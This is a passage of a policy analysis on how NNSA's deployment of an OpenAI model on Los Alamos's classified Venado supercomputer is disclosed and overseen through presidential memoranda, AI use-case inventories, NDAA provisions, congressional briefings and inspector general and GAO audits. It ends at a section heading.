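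Federal policy now favors replacing older models with newer ones. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, requires national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff without delay. It also requires them to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If NNSA follows that second requirement, federal officials should have a record of every significant change to the copy on Venado, including a change of model.

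### What the model does, and within what limits

Neither August notice mentions weapons in its text. The closest reference is to the aging of plutonium, which is in the cores of warheads. Both notices list it beside a much less sensitive example, guardrails against biological threats. The trade press inferred the link to weapons, and Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* described the work as research for the nuclear weapons stockpile. Keating was more direct, writing that the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network so that scientists could use it for weapons research.

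Official descriptions of the work have also become broader. In January 2025 OpenAI said the laboratories' nuclear security program was meant to make nuclear war less likely and to keep weapons and nuclear materials around the world secure. A year later a Los Alamos official described work on less reactive explosives and cheaper weapon components to Keating. By June 2026 NNSA was saying that AI had helped design a flight test vehicle. The model's role may have expanded over those months, or officials may have become more comfortable discussing a role that had not changed. OpenAI may also have preferred to emphasize the parts of nuclear security that few of its customers would object to. Nobody has published a dated list of approved uses, which would distinguish these explanations.

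In both January and August 2025, the laboratory wrote that national laboratories regularly use OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications". This figure covers the whole system of national laboratories, most of which have nothing to do with warheads, so it doesn't measure how much the weapons programs use the model. The January statement came about four months before the weights arrived, and its examples were energy, new materials and quantum algorithms. In August, the laboratory applied the same phrase to "scientific and national security missions". Some of these applications may have been on Venado by then, but the number can't be determined from the phrase.

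Readers of the Vox article could similarly confuse the laboratory's physics simulations with its use of o3. Grider told Keating that scientists can take a weapon, "give it the disease that we want" and blow it up a thousand different ways. He was describing simulations, which the laboratory ran on supercomputers long before it had a language model. Scientists use o3 by typing questions at their desks, much as other people use ChatGPT. A reviewer would want to know how o3's answers are used in the simulation work. If o3 only helps someone write up the results, a mistake will probably be embarrassing and easy to fix. If it chooses the material properties that go into a simulation, a mistake could affect every result that follows.

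The January announcement mentions earlier joint projects that improved AI safety and assessed the reasoning of o1, an older model in the series. OpenAI described working with biologists at the laboratory to assess whether advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. That work examined what a malicious user might learn from a model, but an engineer deciding whether to trust o3 needs to know how often it gives experts wrong answers about aging components. The laboratories have the staff and old test data to measure this, and may well have done so, but they have not published results or announced such a test.

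The fullest public statement about limits is half a sentence from January 2025. OpenAI wrote that its support for nuclear security would come with "careful and selective review of use cases" and with advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. This commitment goes further than either version of NNSA's launch notice, but it does not specify who does the reviewing, whether that person can refuse a use, or whether a scientist with a new kind of task needs another review. OpenAI did not repeat the commitment when it described the Venado deployment in December 2025 or in July 2026, though it may have considered one statement sufficient.

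The special guardrails that Williams mentioned may be looser than the public ones in some respects, although listeners are likely to imagine tighter control when an official says a model has guardrails. A weapons scientist who asks about high explosives needs answers that ordinary ChatGPT would probably withhold. Military customers have also wanted fewer refusals. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a lawsuit had revealed the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" under a different agreement. Fewer refusals don't necessarily make a model less safe when cleared experts use it.

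OpenAI has given specific figures for money and users when the work is not secret. In its July 2026 statement, it promised $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding tool, for about 2,000 researchers in the Genesis Mission, or roughly $2,000 each. It also offered participating researchers up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million. For Venado, there is no published price or number of accounts, and the public can't tell whether the government pays for the model. OpenAI's January 2025 statement mentions some 15,000 scientists, but that figure covers the whole national laboratory system. The memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with DOE in December 2025 doesn't provide the missing figures either, because it is a framework for discussing future projects and leaves the details to follow-on agreements.

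None of these documents contains a report of an incident with the model on Venado, or a statement that there were none. This is almost no evidence of whether one occurred, because a launch notice is published before most of the use has happened, and a company is unlikely to disclose a failure in a statement about scientific leadership.

Keating's visit added the most to what the public knows. It produced the only public date for the delivery of the weights and the only on-the-record account from an official of how quickly scientists came to depend on the model. He also reported that moving Venado to a secure network cut off a number of research projects that were still under way, which NNSA's notice did not mention. The notice listed the machine's achievements in materials science, disease research and the power grid, and explained that the move had always been planned.

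He saw the machine but not the model at work, because officials would not let him ask the model questions. The people he quoted about it worked for the laboratory. A reporter on an escorted tour can learn a lot about what people think of a tool but almost nothing about its error rate. Vox Media also has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, which the article discloses.

### Newer systems and other developers

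NNSA (2026) announced the Aires Tide test vehicle on June 24, calling it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform. It said its engineers used Venado and El Capitan, which is Livermore's largest supercomputer. Williams has said that a commercial frontier model helped with the design. The model was probably one of OpenAI's, since those run on Venado. It matters more whether a commercial model also runs on El Capitan, because that would be a second classified deployment on a much bigger machine. NNSA has not announced one, and El Capitan may have run only conventional simulations for Aires Tide.

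The claimed savings are also hard to interpret. NNSA did not give the cost in dollars or the time in months, or say which older vehicle or process it was comparing Aires Tide with. Most of the savings could have come from the 3D printing.

Six days later NNSA (2026) announced its Amazon cloud for secret and Restricted Data, the first it has approved for such information across its whole complex. NNSA expects to use it for product development, engineering, simulation and data analysis, and it will host the agency's first Genesis Mission work. The notice doesn't include the cost, the number of users or the name of any AI model, so the public can't tell whether a commercial language model runs there. If one does, it could reach more people than the model on Venado, which serves three laboratories. The cloud will also connect the plants that make NNSA's weapon components, where a model's mistake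 could end up in hardware.

In July 2026 NNSA unveiled plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform (NNSA, 2026). Keating reported that the laboratory designed both for AI and that one of them is for weapons research. If the arrangement on Venado is a guide, which models run on Mission will soon matter more than what is left on Venado.

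OpenAI appears to be the only developer that NNSA has publicly connected to classified weapons work. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* also lists Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with chipmakers, cloud companies and consultants. Those agreements cover the whole Genesis Mission, which includes a lot of open science, so being listed doesn't show that a company's model has been used with Restricted Data. But the department was looking for more suppliers, and until late January 2026 it was inviting companies to respond to a request for information titled "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security".

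### Announcements and accountability

NNSA's press officers write notices to recruit staff, credit partners and tell taxpayers that a machine is running, so the notices wouldn't normally include an incident log. NNSA could have tested o3 for months, put strict limits on it and explained all this to people with clearances without announcing any of it. The blanks in the table therefore show what the public doesn't know and are not evidence that the laboratories were careless.

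Even so, the announcements are of some use to overseers. They confirm that a commercial model runs on a classified machine at a weapons laboratory, and they show who supplied it and in which month the government acknowledged this. They also contain promises and claims that somebody with access could check. Because OpenAI and NNSA made these statements publicly, an auditor knows to ask for the minutes of the "careful and selective review" or the calculation behind "15 times cheaper".

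The government publishes one kind of document specifically to account for its use of AI, the yearly use-case inventory. Federal agencies post these inventories under M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies. In its September 2025 compliance plan, the Department of Energy (2025) treats the inventory as part of AI governance, along with a governance board. The *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 consists of two spreadsheets. One is the full list of uses. The other groups common uses into department-wide categories and gives estimated license numbers for each, so the department is already willing to publish rough figures for how many people have access to AI tools in ordinary work.

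The inventory does cover NNSA. The news site FedScoop highlighted an entry for Dataminr software that alerts emergency staff to incidents around NNSA sites and other DOE locations. The entry lists the supplier, the purpose and the month the department began using the software, January 2025. It also includes a frank statement that the AI takes the place of a large team.

Nobody has to write such an entry for o3 on Venado, because M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems. That legal category includes computers used for intelligence or military command and those that handle classified information, and it almost certainly covers Venado. It is a little perverse that software warning of a fire near a weapons plant gets a public entry while a model that answers questions about the weapons needs none. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a complete list of an intelligence agency's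 AI tools would help its targets. But it depends on the kind of system, regardless of how much a given entry would reveal. NNSA has already published the supplier, the model series and the general purpose of the Venado deployment in a press release, and an inventory entry would need little more.

DOE's general policy on generative AI doesn't close the gap either. The Department of Energy (2025) issued it on December 29, promising "stringent standards of integrity, transparency, and accountability". The policy's new requirements apply to the department's own offices and staff. Most of the scientists who use Venado work for contractors, whose use of generative AI remains subject to existing policies, including the general federal law on information security.

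For a time, the government required a second inventory meant for this kind of system. In October 2024, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, also known as NSM-25. Its accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI in national security systems and set minimum risk-management practices for uses it classed as high-impact. It also required agencies to list their high-impact uses every year and report them to the White House. The public would not have seen the list, but a committee or an auditor with clearances could have asked for it by name and noticed if a weapons laboratory's use of a frontier model was missing. DOE does not seem to have disclosed whether it ever compiled a list, or whether it counted the work on Venado as high-impact.

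That inventory no longer has any published authority behind it. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which evidently includes the framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justifies the decision by calling NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework for protecting rights.

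EPIC is correct about the memorandum, but the president did order a replacement policy. He gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue rules for AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements", and told them to keep the rules as close to M-25-21 as was appropriate. The public inventories come from M-25-21, so the new rules could well include some kind of inventory. No replacement appears to have been published. The president also ordered a classified annex by the same date, so the reporting requirements may already be in force where the public can't read them.

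A separate memorandum on cybersecurity, NSPM-12, is more explicit about inventories. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, it sets deadlines of 30 to 120 days for several tasks, including managing inventories of national security systems. Security staff need these lists of computer systems to protect them. Venado should be on one, but an official could complete its entry without mentioning that it runs a language model.

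## What Congress is told

Congress can ask about the model on Venado even though an exemption keeps it out of DOE's public inventory. The committees that oversee NNSA are allowed to see weapons secrets, and their cleared staff can question the people who run the machine. As of early December 2026, the clearest request on the public record was still the briefing on AI in weapons work that the Senate Armed Services Committee had ordered. No statute appears to require NNSA to report regularly on the subject.

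### Which committees, and what reaches them

The House and Senate armed services committees write the NDAA, and each leaves most nuclear weapons matters to its strategic forces subcommittee. The energy and water subcommittees of the two appropriations committees write the bill that funds NNSA. Other committees can also investigate NNSA. The House Energy and Commerce Committee has held hearings on security failures at Los Alamos, and each chamber has an oversight committee that can investigate any agency. But a report that NNSA must send to the armed services and appropriations committees doesn't automatically go to the others.

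Congress's most regular source of information is the budget. Each year DOE sends it a multivolume justification that divides the request by program and explains what the money would buy. For fiscal year 2027, Defense Daily reported, the House Armed Services Committee voted to authorize $32.76 billion for NNSA, slightly less than the request and almost $7 billion more than the previous year's NDAA had authorized. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the weapons share of the House bill at $27.6 billion, slightly more than NNSA requested. The Senate Armed Services Committee published a summary with a single figure, $41.1 billion, for all of DOE's defense work, including the cleanup of old weapons sites.

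None of these totals shows how much NNSA would spend on AI. The Genesis Mission's budget doesn't show it either, because that money is for science in many agencies.

Even an exact figure for spending on AI would be a poor guide to how much the laboratories rely on it. OpenAI offered Genesis researchers coding access worth about $2,000 each. At that price, access for a thousand weapons scientists would cost about $2 million, less than 0.01 percent of the weapons request. Budget staff look hardest at large sums, such as the cost of a plutonium building that is running years late. An appropriations committee could therefore miss the small cost of a model that changes how the laboratories judge every warhead in the stockpile.

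NNSA also sends Congress a stockpile stewardship and management plan, which covers warheads, factories, research and costs for about the next 25 years. It has usually sent a full plan one year and a summary the next. Much of the plan is public, and a classified annex can hold the details about particular weapons. Public editions have for some years listed machine learning among the methods in NNSA's simulation and computing program. A reader can learn from this that the laboratories use AI, but not whether a physicist relied on a commercial model's answer about a particular part. If NNSA covers that in the plan, it probably does so in the annex.

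The annual assessments by the directors of the three laboratories are less familiar but may matter more. The directors judge whether the warheads remain safe and reliable without explosive testing, and the President forwards their assessments to Congress. If scientists used a model to produce some of the evidence behind a director's judgment, a committee would want the assessment to mention this and identify who checked the work. But a director might reasonably consider the model a routine tool that doesn't need mentioning. Because nearly all of this is secret, outsiders can't tell which directors, if any, mention using a model.

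Committees can also ask for information that none of these documents contains. They can question the Administrator at a hearing, usually with an open part and a closed part, within time limits set by the chairman. They can direct a briefing through a committee report, which is quick and needs no vote of the full chamber. Or they can write a recurring report into law, which takes longest but stays in force when the chairman changes and lets staff compare answers from year to year.

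### A limit on what the AI money is for

Congress has already legislated on AI at NNSA once. Section 3117 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, "Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research", was enacted in December 2025. It covers money for AI research, programs that develop or manage the application of AI, and related computers and buildings. NNSA may use that money only "to support the nuclear security missions of the Administration". The limit applies to fiscal year 2026 and every later year, according to the text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

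Under the section, the limit does not prevent another part of DOE, or another agency, from setting up its own lasting program of national security AI research. NNSA's laboratories and plants may help with such a program if the customer is outside DOE and pays the full cost, including electricity and other utilities, and the help doesn't interfere with nuclear security work.

Congress seems to have worried that NNSA's computers and money would subsidize other people's AI. That was a reasonable concern in late 2025, when the White House had just started the Genesis Mission and the weapons laboratories owned some of the best computers in the government. The limit doesn't restrict AI in weapons work, which is one of NNSA's clearest nuclear security missions. It may even steer NNSA's AI spending toward the work that is hardest for outsiders to see.

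The section contains no reporting requirement, so NNSA doesn't have to tell the committees how much it spent on AI, certify that the spending stayed within the limit, or explain how it decides hard cases. Fusion research, for example, could lead to a new source of electricity, but it is also a way to study conditions inside a nuclear explosion, so NNSA could defend a good deal of it as nuclear security. A committee that wanted to know how NNSA decides such cases would have to ask.

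A spending limit still has some value for oversight. NNSA has to keep accounts that show where the money went, and an auditor can compare them with the law. But the comparison would only show whether the money was spent on a purpose the law allows, not whether the AI worked.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

The next NDAA gave the armed services committees a chance to ask for more. In May 2026 the House subcommittee on strategic forces released its part of the bill, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. That part directed NNSA to give three briefings, none of them about AI. They covered a planned facility for staging nuclear material at the Pantex plant in Texas, future experiments in high-yield physics, and supplies of American uranium.

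Elsewhere in the same document, the subcommittee did ask about AI, telling the Missile Defense Agency to explain a modernization plan that included it. The agency had to say what gaps the technology would fill, what the whole project involved, how much it would cost and when it would be finished. The subcommittee also warned against disrupting the agency's mission by moving too fast. Nearly the same request would have suited the weapons laboratories.

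The full House Armed Services Committee debated around 900 amendments in one day in June. It asked NNSA for new briefings on the secure transport of weapons and materials, warhead assembly at Pantex, beryllium, a lithium plant and the size of the workforce (Salem, 2026, *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others*). Another amendment, in a separate package, called for a briefing on how NNSA reports cost growth. Most of these requests concern whether NNSA can build things on time, which is a reasonable concern because it often can't.

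An amendment by Representative Jennifer Kiggans, in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 STR EN BLOC 1*, was the closest the members came to AI. It directs the Secretary of Defense, working with NNSA's Administrator, to brief the committee by March 1, 2027 on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons. The briefing must cover cyber threats, drones and "other risks that could affect nuclear systems". An official could discuss a faulty AI model under that last phrase but would not have to. There were so many amendments that a direct question about AI may also have gone into the committee's full report on the bill, *H. Rept. 119-698* (House Rules Committee, 2026), without the trade press noticing.

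The House bill contains one new reporting duty that could cover AI. The bill would let NNSA use the "other transaction" authority that the Defense Department already has for research and prototypes. The Administrator could delegate this authority only to the Principal Deputy Administrator, so a field office manager couldn't use it to make an agreement with an AI company. From March 1, 2028, NNSA would have to send the four defense committees a yearly report giving the number of these agreements, the participants, the purpose and amount of each, and any recommended changes to the law.

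If NNSA bought a model under the new authority, the committees would learn in writing who supplied it and what it cost. The report would not have to include the model's version, the number of users, the tests before use or anything that went wrong. The stated purpose could be a detailed list of tasks or just the words "AI for national security". The duty covers only agreements that NNSA makes under this authority, so it would exclude an ordinary contract or a deal that the managing contractor signed for its own laboratory. The provision doesn't specify whether the report must be unclassified, and it doesn't require anyone to publish it.

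ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* reports that the House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The copy of the House text on Bill Sponsor, a website that reproduces bills, still contains the section on other transactions, and no section heading in its NNSA part mentions AI. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows that no heading in the NNSA part of the Senate committee's bill mentions AI either. The committee's bill does require briefings on drones that fly near nuclear sites.

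Lawmakers had many questions for the Defense Department about AI. The Senate bill would have the department study whether staff who use AI are losing essential skills. Other headings in the bill refer to sourcing requirements for AI outputs and to a "bill of materials" for AI, presumably a list of a system's components. Both chambers also propose ways for the department to collect reports of AI incidents. It would be sensible to ask about each of these at Venado, whose users quickly came to depend on the model.

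The difference between the two departments may arise because the Defense Department has far more people using AI and dominates the bill. The Senate committee also addressed NNSA in its report, where it ordered the AI briefing. ExchangeMonitor's *SASC advances fiscal 2027 NDAA summary with SLCM-N language* notes that committee members worked on the bill behind closed doors, so they may have asked for more in secret. Congress has shown some interest in AI at the weapons laboratories, but it has publicly asked for only one briefing, which is easier to forget than a yearly report.

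The House and Senate had still not agreed on the bill in the autumn. A Senate vote on whether to take up its version failed 50 to 46 in July (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. Negotiators do not appear to have published a compromise by early December. They often finish in that month and sometimes add provisions that were in neither bill, so the final law could require reporting on AI, or drop the House's report on other transactions.

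The fiscal 2027 spending bill was also late, and Congress had still not settled it as of November 23 (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The House's authorization for NNSA was about $5 billion more than the House Appropriations Committee planned to provide. Appropriators can attach their own directions to the money, so they had another opportunity to ask about AI.

### The Maloy-Jacobs bill

In late July 2026, Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced H.R. 9965, with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as cosponsor. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reports that the bill would direct the Secretary of Energy and NNSA to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. Congress had not released the bill's text when the House left for its August recess.

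The name could describe either of two programs. NNSA might test whether commercial models would help a terrorist or a foreign government build a bomb, or it might test whether the models its own scientists use give reliable answers about American warheads. A model that could not answer questions about nuclear weapons would pass the first test but fail the second.

The bill is more likely to be about testing models for dangerous abilities than about supervising their use in weapons work. "Evaluation" often means such testing in AI policy, and President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, since rescinded, had given NNSA a similar job. The bill also went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, which deals mainly with civilian research. A bill about supervising weapons work would more naturally have gone to Armed Services. I inferred this from the title and committee, and the bill's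 text could prove it wrong.

Even a program of the first kind might help overseers somewhat. NNSA would need a team with clearances, knowledge of weapons physics and practice in finding the faults of language models, and few people have all three. A committee could later ask the same team to test the model on Venado. Jacobs took part in the Armed Services Committee's June debate on nuclear forces, so she is in a good position to suggest it. But the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

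### What a closed briefing can accomplish

If NNSA gives the briefing that the Senate committee asked for, a few officials, perhaps with a laboratory scientist, would show slides for an hour in a secure room in the Capitol. Members of Congress don't need to pass a clearance investigation, but their aides do, and the aides usually prepare the questions. Few aides are cleared for nuclear weapons information, and those who are also have to follow warhead schedules, plutonium production and the cleanup of old sites. They can't take the slides to a university computer scientist and ask whether the testing was any good.

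Nobody who attends a classified briefing can quote it publicly afterwards. The Constitution protects a member who reads a secret aloud on the floor from prosecution, but not from punishment by colleagues, so a member who wants to stay on the committee won't try it. A senator who was alarmed by the briefing could say publicly that she was concerned, and NNSA could reply that it had answered all her questions, but voters would have no way to tell who was right. If the officials took their slides with them, next year's staff might not know what NNSA had promised.

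The officials also choose the slides. They can be honest and still present only the uses that worked, because those are the ones the laboratories wrote up. The committee would have no independent measurement to compare with theirs unless it had requested one.

People who trust the committees counter, with good reason, that agencies have a strong incentive to answer Congress because it controls their budgets. The 2027 bills contain many examples. The Senate bill would restrict the Air Force Secretary's travel money until Congress received a briefing on a project at Lincoln Laboratory, a research center run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It would also withhold some of NNSA's funds until the agency started building two facilities, one for high explosives and one for tritium. Members could add a paragraph withholding part of the Administrator's travel budget until NNSA explained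 how its scientists check the AI model's work. If officials still refused, a committee could subpoena them.

Secrecy does not necessarily prevent congressional oversight. In a closed briefing, a member can ask about a particular warhead and get an answer that no public report could contain. The committees have overseen secret weapons work for decades without publishing most of what they learned.

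This reply establishes that Congress could find out almost anything about the model on Venado, but it is much weaker evidence that Congress has done so. Members use their power over money when they already suspect a problem, usually a delay or a rising cost, which shows up in a budget. A model that is often wrong about how a material ages would not delay the work at first and might speed it up.

Committees can also choose not to request information. In the June debate that Salem describes, Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat, proposed requiring detailed cost and schedule estimates for different rates of producing plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. He said Congress kept making expensive nuclear decisions without enough analysis. Scott DesJarlais, who chaired the subcommittee, answered that the Pentagon had already worked out how many pits it needed, and the committee rejected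 the amendment. DesJarlais may have been right about the number, but the analysis would have helped to show it.

A reasonable objection to adding reports is that agencies already write many that nobody reads. The House bill would require one of the Pentagon and DOE's joint reports on nuclear forces every four years instead of every two, and some of the report's estimates would cover only the period of the Pentagon's regular budget plan, normally five years, instead of 10. A new AI report could easily go unread too. Congress would be more likely to read it if it were short and covered the same few facts each year, as the House's proposed report on other transactions would.

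### What a new majority could change

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Chairmen decide on hearings and subpoenas, and the majority hires most of the committee staff, so a chairman who cared about AI in the weapons laboratories could put the subject on the agenda within weeks. Hearings and briefings don't need the President's signature, but a permanent duty to report would need either his signature or enough votes to override a veto. The easiest place to put that duty is the next NDAA, which President Trump would want for other reasons.

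The new committees will also receive answers to questions their predecessors asked. The House committee set deadlines in March and April 2027 for many of its nuclear briefings, including the one on weapons safety and reliability. Members at that briefing could ask officials whether "other risks" includes the model on Venado.

It's less certain that Democrats would use these powers for this purpose. The letter Democratic senators sent in August was about advanced AI models in general, and Democrats on the House committee have shown more interest in the cost of nuclear weapons than in the software that helps design them. Seth Moulton, the senior Democrat on the strategic forces subcommittee, asked NNSA in June for a briefing on its workforce. Most voters have never heard of Venado, and a new majority will also have many other AI subjects to deal with.

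The committees will also lose some experience in the change. ExchangeMonitor reported that two senior Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee, Rob Wittman and Mike Turner, lost their seats in November. Turner, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, knows how to get answers from people who would rather keep them secret. Their successors may know more about AI, but they will need time to learn which questions about nuclear weapons an agency finds hard to answer.

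## What inspectors general and the GAO have examined

Nobody has published an audit of a commercial AI model in nuclear weapons work. DOE's inspector general and GAO have done related reviews of the department's technology suppliers, NNSA's shrinking staff and AI in the department's intelligence office. Unlike a committee in a closed briefing, auditors can spend a year at a laboratory, ask for the records behind the slides and interview scientists without their managers. They probably have enough legal access to audit the model on Venado.

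### How an audit starts

The DOE inspector general must review some subjects every year, including the department's financial statements and its unclassified cybersecurity. Congress orders other reviews by statute, and the office chooses the rest based on its own assessment of risk or in response to complaints. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025) began with a hotline complaint in February 2024. Inspectors spent a year examining the complaint at Los Alamos and Livermore and did not substantiate it. They learned that NNSA officials disliked how the laboratories cleared some papers for publication but believed they could only advise the contractors to use another process.

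That review took a little over 17 months from complaint to report. If someone had complained about o3 when the government announced it in August 2025, a review of the same length would end in January 2027.

Members of Congress can also ask for a review by letter, though the inspector general may decline. On November 20, 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the two energy and water subcommittees, asked for an evaluation of "Project Velocity," under which DOE revised 46 directives that govern its laboratories and plants and cancelled four more (Senate Appropriations Committee (2026)). DOE describes this as a move from procedural compliance to accountability for performance. The change could affect an AI audit even if none of the directives mentions AI, because auditors usually compare what people did with what the rules required. When DOE removes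 a rule, auditors lose that standard unless someone has defined good performance in its place.

GAO works mostly for Congress, which requests reviews through statutes, committee reports and letters from committees. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can also start a review. Requests in committee reports led to two of GAO's 2026 reviews of NNSA. Senators made one of those requests in 2023, in the report accompanying their fiscal 2024 defense bill, nearly two years before o3 reached Los Alamos. GAO's current reports on NNSA therefore partly reflect senators' concerns from that time.

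### Who can refuse an auditor

The Inspector General Act entitles the Department of Energy's inspector general to the department's records and forbids the Secretary of Energy to stop an audit. The heads of some other departments, including Defense, may block an audit on national security grounds if they explain why to Congress.

GAO also has a legal right to agency records. If an agency refuses, GAO can send a formal demand, wait 20 days and eventually go to court. It can't sue over activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and the President or the White House budget director can block a suit over certain other records. Weapons research at Los Alamos doesn't obviously fit any of these exceptions. But suing is slow and uncertain. GAO sued in 2002 for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case.

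Neither law excuses an auditor from the ordinary rules on Restricted Data. An auditor who wants to read about warhead design must generally have a Q clearance, which DOE grants, and a need to know. NNSA also sorts the most sensitive weapon data into "Sigma" categories, each of which requires its own approval. An official who couldn't lawfully refuse an audit might still delay it by taking months over the paperwork, or might dispute its scope. In a computer security audit, for instance, the laboratory could argue that the auditors need Venado's access logs but not the physics questions scientists typed into the model.

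The inspector general can also subpoena a supplier's documents, and the Atomic Energy Act requires most negotiated contracts for nuclear weapons work to let GAO examine the relevant records of contractors and subcontractors. Auditors may therefore be able to obtain OpenAI's own test results for the copy it delivered, depending on what kind of agreement it signed and with whom. The "other transaction" authority that the House wants to give NNSA could weaken this access. The Defense Department's version requires a clause on GAO access only in agreements worth more than $5 million, and a license for a language model could easily cost less.

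### How a restricted report becomes a public one

When a report contains classified information, the auditors send the full text to officials and committees with clearances and prepare a public version, which DOE reviews before release. Because DOE controls the declassification of Restricted Data, it has considerable influence over what the public can read about its failings. In its public versions, GAO normally discloses that a fuller report exists and describes in general terms what it left out.

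The inspector general has recently withheld reports that weren't classified. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) summarizes an audit by the accounting firm KPMG. The office released only a cover memo and a page of highlights because the full report contains controlled unclassified information, a label for sensitive material that isn't classified. The released pages show that KPMG found eight areas for improvement and made 11 recommendations, all of which the department accepted. The highlights don't identify the laboratories or systems that had the problems.

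An audit of the model on Venado would involve much more sensitive material, and its public version might be even shorter. Outsiders could still learn from a page like KPMG's that an audit had taken place, when it was done, and how many problems needed fixing, none of which they know now.

### What the inspector general has found about AI

The DOE Office of Inspector General has published only one audit that is mainly about AI, *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024). It came out in December 2024, five months before o3 reached Los Alamos. An intelligence law for fiscal 2023 required the audit, which covers the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, the office that handles intelligence work across the department.

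The auditors checked 13 of the law's requirements and concluded that the office had met one, by appointing an official to lead its AI work. It couldn't do much about most of the others, because the Director of National Intelligence had to act first. The only unmet requirement that was entirely the office's responsibility was a report to Congress on how it was adopting AI. The report was due in June 2023, and in late 2024 managers promised it by the end of February 2025.

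Other details are more worrying than the score. The intelligence office's chief information officer told the auditors that his staff had no experience deploying AI. The office had no AI-specific policy and planned to rely on traditional computer controls, such as managing changes to a system's settings. Those controls can show whether someone has altered a model, but they don't help when a model works as designed but gives a wrong answer.

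In the audit's one sentence directly about nuclear weapons, the auditors listed as a positive step the intelligence office's work with NNSA "to enable work with restricted data on accredited computer systems that host AI models". So the two offices were preparing computers for using AI with weapons secrets before the Venado deployment. The auditors did not name the models or assess how well they worked.

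The auditors didn't test any AI models. They stayed at headquarters, interviewed federal staff and read documents, and their scope excluded AI that the national laboratories had built for other intelligence agencies. The office has since dropped the audit from its list of unfinished recommendations, which suggests that it considers all three of the audit's recommendations complete. Those recommendations concerned an overdue report, funding and training, so completing them wouldn't show whether any AI system gives reliable answers.

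A year later the office returned to AI in a broader document, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). The inspector general wrote that the department "should establish a comprehensive governance framework" for AI and added that, according to an official, an AI strategy and compliance plan was in development. MeriTalk overstated this when it reported that DOE "lacks" a department-wide framework for governing AI. The original uses "lacks" about cybersecurity, where the department has no central structure for overseeing risk. The document suggests that in December 2025 the inspector general considered DOE's AI governance unfinished, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody was governing AI.

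It doesn't discuss AI in weapons work either. Its national security section covers plutonium pits and the theft of research, while AI appears under technology, with the department's chief information officer as the responsible office. But it also explains why a framework from the chief information officer might not reach a weapons laboratory. Some sites take cybersecurity direction from the field office that oversees them rather than the chief information officer, and some have resisted headquarters' instructions as "unfunded mandates". No fiscal 2027 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, but the last one was dated December 17, so a new one may be close.

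The inspector general's yearly cybersecurity review produced 33 findings for fiscal 2025, 13 of them repeats from earlier years (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026). All 33 concerned unclassified systems, so the review isn't much help in assessing Venado, which is now a classified system.

### Who leads the inspector general's office

The Senate must confirm the inspector general. Teri Donaldson, who signed the 2024 audit, appeared before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee in 2018 at its *Full Committee Hearing to Consider DOE Nominees*. President Trump removed her in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. Sarah Nelson, whose permanent job is assistant inspector general for management, has run the office without confirmation since at least August 2025. Kaptur and Murray addressed her as acting inspector general in their November 2026 letter.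 The President doesn't appear to have nominated anyone for the post.

An acting inspector general has the same legal powers as a confirmed one but may hesitate to challenge the department over access to weapons data. Donaldson's removal shows, though, that confirmation offers limited protection. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 27 audit and inspection reports for the six months to March 2026, more than in the same period a year earlier, and states that the department did not interfere with the office's independence.

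Money may be a bigger constraint. In its fiscal 2027 request, the Department of Energy proposed cutting the inspector general's base budget to $77.4 million. The same request lists the department's "new and expanding artificial intelligence program" among the risky areas the inspector general's office would watch. This is the best public sign that the inspector general intends to examine AI more closely, though the phrase could easily refer to the open science in the Genesis Mission.

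### GAO on buildings, projects and people

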